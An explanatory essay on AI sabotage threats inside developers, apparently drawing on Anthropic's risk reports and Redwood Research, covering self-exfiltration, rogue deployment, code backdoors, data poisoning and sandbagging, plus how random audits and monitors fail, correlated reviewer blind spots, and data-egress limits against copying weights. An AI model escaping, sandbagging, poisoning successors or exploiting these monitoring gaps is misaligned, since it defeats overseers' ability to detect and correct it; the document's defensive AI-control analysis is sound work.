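# Sorting AI sabotage threats by reversibility, detection latency and number of actions

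## The threats and the three properties used to sort them

In the study of AI risk, sabotage means an AI model tampering with the systems or decisions of the organisation that uses it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. This definition follows the *Sabotage Risk Report* published in February 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The main concern is a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, rather than people who deliberately misuse an AI. Such a model could do the most damage inside the company that builds it. Some of that damage would be irreversible within hours, while some would build up over months and leave time to correct it, so a safeguard that works well against one threat can be nearly useless against another.

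### Why the company's own model has so much access

Companies that build AI models use them to build the next ones, partly because they are short of people. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that technical talent is scarce and that it has a strong incentive to let its models replace as much of its staff's skill and judgement as they can. By April 2026 the company was using Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to write code, generate data, and work on research, model training, security and product safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), people interacted frequently with the model in some of these settings but not in others.

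Delegation on this scale is recent. In the summer of 2025, Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, according to the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025). Less than a year later, Mythos Preview could handle a wide range of tasks that take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability.

An agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using software tools, needs access to code to edit it and access to chips to run experiments. Most of Anthropic's technical staff can collect large amounts of sensitive material without meeting a barrier, and agents that work for them can have similar access. Anthropic noted in the pilot that customer data is the exception. Mythos Preview could use computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic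 still concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the concerning actions, and that limits on access could not by themselves rule out any of the threats.

Although millions of people outside Anthropic use its models, the company expects a substantial fraction of the total catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from internal use. Models get their most powerful access inside the company, and get it earliest, with large amounts of computing power within reach. Questions about a model's own survival are also most likely to come up there, and tampering could do most to change the later course of AI development. Some models have no outside users at all. *Anthropic Risk Report*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 report, describes a "Model 2" that Anthropic is keeping for internal use. Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's test of how well a model can substitute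 for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

### Five threats

- In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers its developer does not control. Whoever holds a copy can run it, so the model could carry on there without monitoring, and criminals would have one more place to steal it from.
- A rogue internal deployment is an AI running on its developer's own computers without the usual safeguards. It might occupy chips of its own or draw on the company's model service through a specially privileged connection, and it could then serve as a base for the other threats.
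- The model can insert vulnerabilities, weak points that let an intruder into a system, in the code it writes for the company. Anthropic's version of this threat has a later misaligned model as the intruder, one that finds the weak point more easily than the company's engineers do.
- The model can poison the training data of a successor model, a later model whose training it helps to build, when its job is to write or edit that data. The successor might then pursue a goal of the earlier model's choosing, perhaps only in certain circumstances.
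- The model can do research badly on purpose, either by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, or by falsifying a few results that matter. Anthropic worries chiefly about safety research, since a company misled by bad findings may come to trust a safeguard that does not work.

### Reversibility, detection latency and number of actions

Reversibility is whether people can undo the harm, how many hours or days they have to do so, and how much money or how many hours of work it takes. For example, suppose a computer's recycle bin erases a file 30 days after someone deletes it. Until then, the owner can restore the file with a click. Afterwards, a data-recovery firm may be able to restore it for a fee. The response window is the time from the bad action to the point after which nobody can undo its harm. For the file, that is 30 days, or a little longer if a firm can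 still recover it.

Detection latency is the time from a bad action to someone recognising it as bad, again measured in hours or days. A thief's purchase on a stolen card number may show up in the cardholder's banking app within minutes, but if she checks her transactions only at the end of the month, the latency is weeks. Similarly, AI developers log much of what their models do, but a bad action is still undetected if nobody has read the log entry, or if an engineer has read it and taken the action for an honest error. Detection helps to undo the harm only if the latency plus the time staff need to respond is shorter than the response window. The owner of the deleted file can get it back if she notices the loss on day 20, but probably not if she notices on day 40.

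Number of actions is how many separate bad actions the AI must take before serious harm results. A burglar can empty a safe in one visit, whereas a cashier who pockets £2 a shift needs 500 shifts to take £1,000, and each theft looks like a counting error. Often we can estimate the number only to an order of magnitude. Counting also needs a convention for where one action ends and the next begins, since copying a large file may take a dozen commands but only one decision. A concentrated threat needs few bad actions or very little time, while a diffuse threat needs many bad actions over a long period, each of them minor on its own.

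A threat's rating on one of the three properties doesn't determine its rating on the others. For example, an AI could post confidential documents on the public internet in a single action. The company might find out within the hour, but nobody could undo the leak.

### Anthropic's table of October 2025

The closest published sorting is a table in a pilot report that Anthropic finished in October 2025. In the post introducing it, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise as practice for an obligation the company would have once its models became more capable. The report covers Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

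Anthropic described nine pathways to catastrophe, each a bad intermediate outcome that could lead to one. For each pathway, the table gives the frequency of the misaligned actions required (how often the model would have to act badly) and their complexity (how difficult the hardest single action would be). The remaining columns list what Anthropic calls mitigating factors, which are reasons to think the harm is unlikely. "Lack of propensity" is evidence that the model has no inclination to try, and "monitoring" is the company's ability to detect an attempt and respond. A grade of "weak" under monitoring means that Anthropic takes little comfort from its monitoring on that pathway, not that the threat is weak.

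Six of the nine rows concern the five threats, because Anthropic splits bad research in two.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring | Other moderate or strong factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low | High | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes; security of the weights; limited ability to operate alone |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability to take complex actions on internal systems |
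| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | None listed |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | None listed |
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak | Limited dependence on AI for safety research |

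The other three rows dealt with leaks of company secrets, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and sabotage of decisions inside major governments.

Frequency and complexity determined which evidence could support the argument for low risk. If a pathway requires very difficult actions, a model that struggles with difficult tasks will probably fail visibly. If it requires bad actions in many unrelated settings, the model must have consistent dangerous goals, and tests of its behaviour have a fair chance of revealing them. If a pathway requires neither, these arguments offer little support, and the case for low risk has to rest on specific safeguards. Leaks were the clearest example, with low frequency and low complexity, and Anthropic named them as the pathway it was least able to rule out.

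Of the three properties, only the number of actions has its own column, labelled "frequency". It is sorted into three bands without figures, and Anthropic presents the ratings as rough. A single rating can also cover two stages with different frequencies. Self-exfiltration is rated "low", although Anthropic explained in its February 2026 report that starting one would take a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions, while keeping a copy running outside the company would need bad behaviour of moderate frequency.

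The table has no column for detection latency. The monitoring grade combines the chance of noticing an attempt with the ability to do something about it, but it doesn't measure delay, so a check that usually finds bad code overnight could earn the same grade as one that usually finds it after three months. Delay is mentioned only in the text. In one footnote, for instance, Anthropic counts any rogue deployment lasting less than a few days as targeted sabotage of research.

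Reversibility is also discussed only in the prose. Anthropic expected to be able to reverse most of the harm from targeted research sabotage if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly, but it did not quantify either the reversibility or the detection time. It judged that self-exfiltration had relatively low potential for catastrophic or irreversible harm compared with most other pathways. That judgement concerns what an escaped model could go on to do and does not address whether anyone could recover the copied weights.

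Complexity does not correspond to any of the three properties. It measures how hard a threat is for a particular model to carry out, and that difficulty falls as models improve. Reversibility does not depend on the model's skill in this way, since a copied file is equally hard to recall whichever model copied it. The complexity column is therefore useful for judging Opus 4 but much less useful for comparing the threats.

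METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1 was low. One disagreement slightly reduced its confidence in that conclusion, although it considered the possibility unlikely and did not think it led to significant risk. Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal review team at Anthropic both endorsed the overall risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, so individual cells of the table could still contain errors.

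### The revisions of February, April and August 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic cut the nine pathways to eight by dropping leaks, plausibly because they were the pathway it had described in the pilot as furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. The same eight appear in the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment of the company's models. Anthropic kept the frequency and complexity ratings of the remaining eight and its overall verdict, but it downgraded monitoring for self-exfiltration from a strong mitigating factor to a moderate one.

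METR (2026) again agreed with the assessment of "very low but not negligible", but it called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of capability. Such a record is reasonable evidence for a released model, but there is none for a model that a company has not released, such as Model 2, so an assessment of that model would have to rely more on the weaker claims.

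The April report covered Mythos Preview and had six pathways. Anthropic left out the two that involve other organisations because only a small set of customers had access to the model. It also dropped the frequency and complexity column, although the text still touches on how often a model would have to act and how hard the actions would be. The two remaining columns of grades can be compared across the reports. Where a cell in the table below has three grades, they are for October, February and April, in that order.

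| Pathway | Monitoring | Lack of propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | Strong, moderate, weak | Moderate throughout |
| Rogue internal deployment | Weak throughout | Moderate, moderate, weak |
| Code backdoors | Moderate throughout | Moderate throughout |
| Data poisoning | Moderate, moderate, weak | Strong, strong, moderate |
| Targeted research sabotage | Moderate throughout | Moderate throughout |
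| Diffuse sandbagging | Weak throughout | Strong, strong, moderate |

Every change in these two columns is a downgrade, but there were some upgrades elsewhere. For diffuse sandbagging, the February report treated limited dependence on AI as a weak reassurance. In April, Anthropic replaced this with the fact that staff do not trust the model's work without checking it, which it graded as a moderate reassurance.

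In April, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered the model the best-aligned it had released. Mythos Preview was much more capable, worked more autonomously and was better at getting around restrictions, so a given inclination to misbehave had become more dangerous. The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

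Reversibility became more important to the argument after the pilot, which had no general rule for pathways with unrecoverable actions. In April, Anthropic wrote that some pathways involve such actions, and that asynchronous monitoring, which examines a model's work after the fact, is unsuitable for those pathways. They need measures that stop an action before it takes effect.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The new report covered Mythos 5 and Model 2 up to 15 July and restored the two pathways outside Anthropic, bringing the total back to eight. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company attributed the rise to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the separate claims in the report still added up to a very low risk from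 the covered pathways, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because it had become more uncertain.

Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment was unlikely to appear in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to be misaligned, but it became less confident of this after the hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The new rating therefore reflects doubt about the argument at least as much as any measured increase in danger. thezvi agrees that the uncertainty justified a "low" rating, and adds that the overall rating could not have been lower anyway, because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low".

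His larger objection is to the list of pathways. A company that prepares an answer to each of eight listed threats has shown that it can deal with those eight, but it has learned much less about the threats nobody thought of, because the eight are not a fair sample of them. He also finds several of the eight cartoonishly villainous compared with the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face hack, where most of the harm was incidental to what the agents were doing. Anthropic has partly met this second point, since it already counted actions that raise risk as a side effect in its April report, whether or not the model intended it. It has also never claimed that the list is complete. Intention makes little difference to the three properties. If an agent leaves a security hole behind because it helped finish a task, the company has as long to close the hole as if the agent had meant harm.

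The August report also groups the threats by reversibility, which the pilot's table did not do. For most of the reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitors could see them, and that the company would detect at least one and then limit the harm. This argument is weaker for irreversible threats, where the first success may be enough. Anthropic classes self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment as irreversible and argues separately that it would catch and contain both. It also argues separately that diffuse sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff may well notice it. thezvi accepts that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time, though he is less sure about poor work caused by a lack of motivation. He rejects the claim that Anthropic could contain the harm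 once a model had copied itself out.

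## When auditing works and when training works

A developer can defend itself against a misaligned model by auditing or by training. Auditing means examining selected actions or outputs to find the bad ones, before or after they take effect. Training means grading samples of the model's work and updating the model to make bad behaviour rarer. Auditing can succeed by finding a single bad action, if the auditor finds it in time. Training needs a supply of bad actions to learn from, so it suits threats in which each bad action does little harm on its own.

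### Low-stakes situations

The case for training rests on an idea from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he called a situation low-stakes if no small number of the AI's decisions matters much, so that only its average behaviour over periods much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it matters. In such a situation, an AI could not quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. If it tried, the developer would keep grading and retraining it, changing its behaviour before anything irreversible happened.

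A model may behave badly in situations unlike those it trained on. This normally worries developers, but they can tolerate it when the stakes are low, because the model does little damage before they train it on the new cases and it adapts.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose the AI makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most a single decision can change the value of the outcome, if the AI behaves as intended from then on. Let k be the retraining delay, counted in decisions, so that what the developer learns from one decision can affect the model k decisions later. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a model that always behaves as intended, to grow no faster than ρk√T.

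The product ρk is the damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect. Suppose a coding model makes 10,000 decisions a day and the company retrains it weekly, so k is 70,000. If the worst decision wastes £1 of staff time, ρk is £70,000, which a large company can absorb. If one decision could hand the weights to a criminal, ρ is so large that no realistic retraining schedule would help. Because of the square root, four times as many decisions only double the limit on the total loss, so the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks as use continues.

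Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for the standard training method when the function it minimises is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural network training minimises functions that are not convex, but Christiano argues informally that a similar limit should still hold, and wrote that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

He also assumes that the developer can grade every decision perfectly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests a limit of ρk√T + ρε′T, which drops this assumption. Here ε′ is the share of mistakes that training leaves behind. The added term, ρε′T, grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. Retraining can remove the errors that graders recognise, but the remaining errors accumulate for as long as the model is in use.

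A low-stakes situation can therefore still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could cause enormous trouble there if people could not understand what the steps were doing.

### How random audits fail

Reviewing everything a model does usually takes too much effort. If engineers had to check every line of AI-written code, they might do better to write it themselves. It takes less effort to train the model and then have experts examine a random sample of its real work, perhaps 2% of its actions. The sample has to come from real work because a model might behave well on tasks it recognises as training and badly on the rest.

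In an auditing failure, a reviewer examines a bad action and does not recognise it as bad. In a concentrated failure, the AI causes irreversible harm in so few actions, or in so little time, that the audit cannot prevent it. The sample may contain none of the bad actions because there were too few of them, or it may contain several but the harm is complete before the first review ends. For example, if 1,000 copies of a model each take one bad action within the same half-hour, a 2% sample will contain about 20 of those actions, but a review that takes two hours will finish too late to prevent the harm.

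The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better reviewers or tools reduce auditing failures. If the sample misses the bad actions, the developer needs a larger or better-chosen sample, and if verdicts come too late, it needs faster review or a way to delay actions. Running one copy at a time and waiting for each verdict would also solve the timing problem, but would remove most of the value of using AI.

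In a low-stakes situation, only auditing can fail, because serious harm takes so many actions over such a long period that the audited sample will include plenty of them. Either auditing or training can fail against a high-stakes threat. For example, a model might break into a company's servers in a handful of actions that even the best reviewer would consider harmless.

### The chance of catching at least one bad action

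Let s be the share of actions that the developer reviews, d the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad action on seeing it, and n the number of bad actions. To catch a particular bad action, the developer has to include it in the sample and the reviewer has to recognise it, which happens with probability sd. The developer therefore misses it with probability 1 − sd. If the bad actions are independent, meaning that the result for one has no bearing on the result for another, the developer misses all n with probability (1 − sd)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catch is

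1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ

Suppose the developer reviews a fifth of all actions, reviewers recognise a quarter of the bad ones they see, and the AI needs ten bad actions to cause a catastrophe. Then the chance of catching any one bad action, sd, is 1/20, and the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Perfect reviewers would raise this to 89%, and having the same reviewers examine every action would raise it to 94%. This case is both an auditing failure and a concentrated failure, since improving either the reviewers or the coverage would have made a catch likely.

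| Share reviewed (s) | Chance of recognition (d) | Bad actions (n) | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 10 | 40% |
| 20% | 100% | 10 | 89% |
| 100% | 25% | 10 | 94% |
| 2% | 100% | 1 | 2% |
| 2% | 100% | 20 | 33% |
| 2% | 100% | 149 | 95% |
| 2% | 25% | 598 | 95% |

If auditors check a fraction s of an AI's actions and recognise a bad action they check with probability d, the AI must take about 3/(sd) bad actions before they have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Auditing 2% of actions is therefore a reasonable defence against a threat that needs thousands of bad actions, but almost no defence against a threat that needs only one.

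The rows with perfect recognition are optimistic. *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, found that neither leading models nor people with AI assistance reliably caught sabotage in nine research codebases.

However, a developer can focus its sample on suspicious actions instead of choosing at random. The s in the formula is the chance that a bad action ends up in the sample, which can be much higher than the share of all actions that experts read. Suppose an automated check scores every action for suspiciousness and experts read the top 2%. If half of the bad actions are in that 2%, s is 50%. If the experts also recognize every bad action they read, five bad actions are enough for a 97% chance of catching at least one.

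### Where independence fails

A recognition rate of 25% could mean that a reviewer has a one-in-four chance of recognising any bad action, or that reviewers always recognise one type of bad action and never recognise three equally common others. In the second case, suppose the model picks one of the four types at random and uses it for all ten actions. The chance of a catch is then a quarter of the 89% probability that at least one action is reviewed, or 22%, compared with the 40% that the formula gives. More bad actions would barely raise this chance, which can never exceed 25%.

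Shared blind spots are a particular concern when AI models do the reviewing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, and for models that shared a developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise, even after allowing for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

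The newest evidence suggests that using a different kind of reviewer may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of AI judge made correlated errors. More expensive versions from each vendor had the same problem. A judge of the second type from another vendor showed correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded material. The data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training habits and disagreement among the human raters.

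All three papers are about answering questions or grading, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for sabotage. It could be large enough to matter. If three AI reviewers each recognise a quarter of bad actions and their errors are independent, at least one of them will recognise a given bad action 58% of the time. If they have identical blind spots, the figure stays at 25%.

Some actions are bad only in combination. For example, two pieces of code may each look correct but make conflicting assumptions that together create a vulnerability. If a reviewer has to see both pieces to notice the problem, random auditing will rarely catch it, because a 2% sample includes both in only 1 of 2,500 cases.

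Dependence between actions can also help the developer. Once reviewers recognise one bad action, they will presumably reread related work, which makes the others easier to find.

### When review has to block

The formula gives the chance of a catch but not its timing. If detection latency plus response time is longer than the response window, review after the fact comes too late. The developer then needs blocking review, which holds an action until a reviewer approves it.

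Suppose reviewers check an AI's actions every night, take two hours to reach a verdict, and need another hour to revoke its access. A bad action taken just after one check would continue for 27 hours before anyone stopped it. That is fast enough for a code change that ships three days later, but much too slow for a leak that can't be undone after ten minutes. The developer should plan for a delay close to the slowest case, because the average is only 15 hours, and some harms that become irreversible after 20 hours would still be caught too late.

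A review produces a verdict only when the reviewer is confident enough to act. A company might use several levels of review: an automated check, a five-minute look by one person, a two-hour review, and a two-day examination by a small team. If the person with five minutes finds an action odd but isn't confident enough to halt the work, the company has to wait for a slower review, and the harm may be complete by the time that review finishes.

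With random sampling, detection latency also includes the wait until a recognisable bad action turns up in the sample. If an AI takes five bad actions a day, and the developer samples 2% of actions and recognises 25% of the bad ones it samples, the first catch will take about 40 days on average. Reaching a 95% chance of a catch will take about 120 days. Sampling can therefore be too slow even for a diffuse threat if the harm becomes serious within a month or two.

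The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, follows an older version of the timing rule. Its glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets detection time at roughly the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb. The rule for AI is somewhat stricter because it also leaves time to respond.

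The IAEA also treats amount and speed as separate problems. Heinonen (2017) describes an inspection goal with two components. The quantity component concerns whether a significant amount has gone missing over a period, usually a year, and the timeliness component concerns abrupt diversions. In practice the IAEA puts more emphasis on quantity. The same emphasis would be a mistake for an AI developer facing a threat that is over in minutes.

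Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* recommends sometimes blocking suspicious actions if something very bad can happen in a few actions or a short time. For most other threats, it accepts slower review after the fact. Blocking delays useful work, so a company that does it needs quick reviewers and a good way to choose which actions to hold. Redwood Research says the threats that need blocking mostly involve breaches of basic security rules, such as the rule that every agent must be monitored. Sabotaging work usually takes many bad actions, but a few could ruin some critical outputs. Redwood Research expects those outputs to be fairly easy to identify in advance and review closely.

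Such harm may leave ample time for review, as one reader pointed out. A poisoned batch of training data does nothing until someone trains a model on it, and dangerously insecure code may rarely run. This changes which defence the company should choose. The company has to check every critical output of this kind, because a random sample would probably miss the harmful one, but it can spend days on each check.

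| | Harm soon becomes irreversible | Harm stays reversible for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **Few bad actions needed** | Hold every risky action until a reviewer approves it | Review every critical output before anyone relies on it |
| **Many bad actions needed** | Pause the model automatically when suspicious actions become unusually frequent | Audit a random sample and retrain |

Many threats fall between these extremes. A threat can also move between cells. If an AI becomes more capable, it may need fewer actions to do the same harm. If a company starts releasing code daily instead of monthly, its reviewers have far less time to check each release.

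### How many graded examples training needs

Training suffices only if the developer correctly grades enough bad actions, and updates the model, before serious harm results. Nobody knows precisely how many are enough. Scheming models hide their misaligned goals and work against their developer's safeguards. *What if getting strong evidence of scheming isn't the end* guesses that after catching 10 to 1,000 escape attempts by such models, a developer would probably have enough data to remove most of the risk from such attempts, by training or by more elaborate methods.

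Collecting even the smallest number of examples in that range takes many more bad actions than catching one. Out of n bad actions, reviewers correctly identify nsd on average. If sd is 1/20, as in the earlier example, the developer needs about 200 bad actions to collect 10 examples and about 20,000 to collect 1,000. Now consider a threat that causes serious harm after 50 bad actions. An audit has a 92% chance of catching at least one of them, but it will yield only two or three examples on average, which is probably too few to train on. If the threat instead needs 100,000 minor actions, the developer can expect 5,000 examples, and most of them will arrive before the harm is serious.

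Poor recognition also does more damage in training than in auditing. An auditor who overlooks a bad action only misses a chance to catch it, but a grader who mistakes bad work for good rewards it, and the training update may make such work more common. At a recognition rate of 25%, graders would reward three bad actions for every one they penalised. The model could then drift towards the kinds of bad behaviour its graders don't notice. This is a serious problem for threats such as a small drop in research quality, where any single piece of work may just look mediocre.

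Buhl and colleagues show what a fuller argument for training would need by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their hypothetical AI agent does one to two weeks' worth of human research in an offline data centre over a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. It sends back a paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. Training continues throughout, to keep the agent's share of bad actions below some level ε.

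The argument also requires that unacceptable harm takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. For example, if a run contains 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, we should expect at most about 10 bad ones, which is well below a Z of 100. But ten runs could contain 100 bad actions in total, so the developer has to isolate the runs to stop harm from building up from one to the next. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. They also note that Z could fall as continued training makes the agent more capable.

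An average rate of 0.1% over 100 such runs could also mean that 99 runs contained no bad actions and one contained 1,000, ten times as many as the agent needs. The developer would have to show that the rate stays low within each run, which is much harder to establish from a small sample.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in high-stakes settings. If a few bad actions can do unacceptable harm, a low error rate isn't good enough, and retraining on errors comes too late. As a partial remedy, they propose applying similar checks to candidate actions before the agent carries any out. They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, even for low-stakes settings.

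### Why one clear catch may end a model's use

For irreversible threats, withdrawing a model caught in a serious sabotage attempt may be safer than retraining it. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* considers a developer that catches 99% of a misaligned model's escape attempts, while the other 1% succeed. If the developer changes nothing after a catch and the model makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

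If the developer instead withdraws the model after the first catch, the model gets only one attempt, and the chance of an escape is 1%. Redwood Research also considers a developer that keeps using the model but halves the model's chance of success after every catch, which makes the total risk about 2%. Continued use can therefore be almost as safe as withdrawal, but only if the developer learns a great deal from each catch.

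Redwood Research is unsure whether retraining the model on a caught sabotage attempt would be wise, although it could add some reliability. The model might learn which safeguards the developer uses and which approaches fail. It might also stop repeating that particular attempt while remaining just as inclined to make others, which would make it a less useful example for the developer to study. If the developer caught fewer attempts after retraining, it couldn't easily tell whether the model was making fewer or hiding them better.

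Withdrawing a model also has downsides, so the evidence against it has to be clear. A security hole in a piece of code is weak evidence of misalignment, because honest programmers often leave them too. The hole is much harder to explain as a mistake if one copy of the model inserts it, another avoids writing the test that would reveal it, and a third tries to use it. Redwood Research would want to be extremely confident before withdrawing a model, which would probably take a long investigation with the model switched off.

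Some developers may consider it dangerous to stop, for instance because less careful rivals would carry on. Redwood Research gives an optimistic example in which continued use is defensible. Before the catch, the developer sees a 25% chance that its model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would escape, so the overall risk is 2.5%. The catch proves that the model is scheming, but the developer also understands the threat better and improves its safeguards, which cuts the chance of escape, and so the overall risk, to 2%. If the developer had learned nothing from the catch, the risk would have risen to 10%.

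*What if getting strong evidence of scheming isn't the end* suggests that careful continued use would probably add one to five times the risk the developer had already run before catching the model scheming. That might be acceptable if the alternatives are bad enough, but the paper still calls the practice likely to be highly risky.

Redwood Research argues that companies should commit to a policy before they catch a model attempting sabotage. Many people will oppose a shutdown, and customers may have contracts that penalise the company if the model becomes unavailable. The time executives spend arguing about a shutdown is part of the response time. If they need three days to agree, a detection system that works within an hour still leaves the model running for three days.

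## Copying the model's weights to outside computers

Withdrawing a model protects a developer only while it controls every copy, and self-exfiltration takes that control away.

The model first has to copy its weights to an outside computer. To keep running, the copy then needs computers that are powerful enough, and enough money or stolen access to keep using them.

### Getting out and surviving outside

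An AI agent has almost no innocent reason to send a model's weights to an outside server, so a reviewer who sees the attempt should recognise it. Detection latency could be seconds if someone is watching the agent work, or about a day if a monitor reads the logs overnight. Staff can prevent the harm by cutting the connection before the transfer finishes.

Staying in operation takes much longer than copying the weights. The copy would have to rent or break into suitable machines, install the software that runs it, pay its bills and avoid attention for weeks or months. Most of the people who could notice it would work outside the AI developer, for example at a cloud company or a bank. In 2025, Anthropic expected that an escaped model would struggle to deal with its computing provider and its sources of money without arousing suspicion. But many of its actions would look ordinary, because legitimate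 customers also rent chips to run AI models.

| | Getting the weights out | Surviving outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of actions** | Few, mostly highly suspicious | Many, over weeks or months |
| **Detection latency** | Seconds to about a day with good monitoring | Days to months, and often dependent on outsiders |
| **Reversibility** | Complete until the transfer finishes, then none | People can shut down the copies they find, but can't confirm that they found them all |

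### Why nobody can recall a copy

A developer normally controls a model through the computers that run it. The developer can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off, but none of this affects a copy on somebody else's computer.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, already face this problem. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, explains in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that nobody can patch the weaknesses of such a model once the defender no longer hosts the weights. Users can also cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. An escaped model would be at least as hard to correct, and its developer might not know where it was.

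A court could order a cloud company to wipe a server holding the weights, but whoever controlled the server, human or AI, could already have copied them elsewhere. Inspecting the server could not rule this out. The response window therefore closes when the first transfer completes, even if the copy does nothing harmful for months.

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that detecting a successful escape and responding quickly could still significantly reduce its impact. This is plausible for whatever the copy does next, because the developer could warn cloud companies and likely targets, but it would not get the weights back.

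### How a limit on outgoing data sets the window

A developer can lengthen the response window by limiting how fast data leaves its data centres. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, and the company limits outgoing data to 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second. Copying the weights then takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. In general, the shortest possible transfer time in seconds is

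8 × (size in bytes) ÷ (limit in bits per second)

The model might also copy out a smaller model instead of itself, which Anthropic includes in its description of the threat. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues used a publicly available model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Weights of that size would take far less time to copy out than the larger model's own.

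| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 4.4 hours | 16 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11 days |

The nightly review described earlier could take 27 hours to stop a bad action in the worst case. At 100 megabits per second, it would still stop the copying of the larger model about 17 hours before it finished, but the smaller model would be fully copied long before the review could stop it. A company that set its limit based only on its largest model could lose a smaller one before anyone read the logs.

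The calculation assumes that the limit covers all outgoing traffic combined and that none of the weights have left already. If staff interrupt the 44-hour transfer after 30 hours, about two-thirds of the file is already outside, and a second attempt would need only 14 more hours. So after cutting the connection, staff also have to withdraw the agent's access and find out what happened before they reconnect anything.

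Companies can work within such limits because text needs little bandwidth. At roughly six bytes a word, 100 megabits per second can carry about two million words every second. Images, video and large datasets need much more, so a company that sends those to its customers would have to accept a shorter window or route them separately.

Anthropic limits outgoing data, and wrote that this makes stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. This approval is a blocking review, so it can work however little time there is to respond.

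### Why training is a poor main defence

A developer can't safely wait for enough failed escape attempts to train on, because one may succeed first. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of catching ten before one succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Ten is the low end of the 10-to-1,000 range quoted earlier for how many caught attempts a developer might need. The chance of catching 100 before one succeeds is about 1 in 38,000.

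A model would probably make far fewer attempts than that. Anthropic thinks monitoring would probably detect a failed attempt and give the company time to add safeguards. It also calculated that a model deciding independently whether to attack at each of many good opportunities has at most about a 37% chance of attacking exactly once. A second attempt gives auditors another chance to catch the model, but two examples provide almost no training data.

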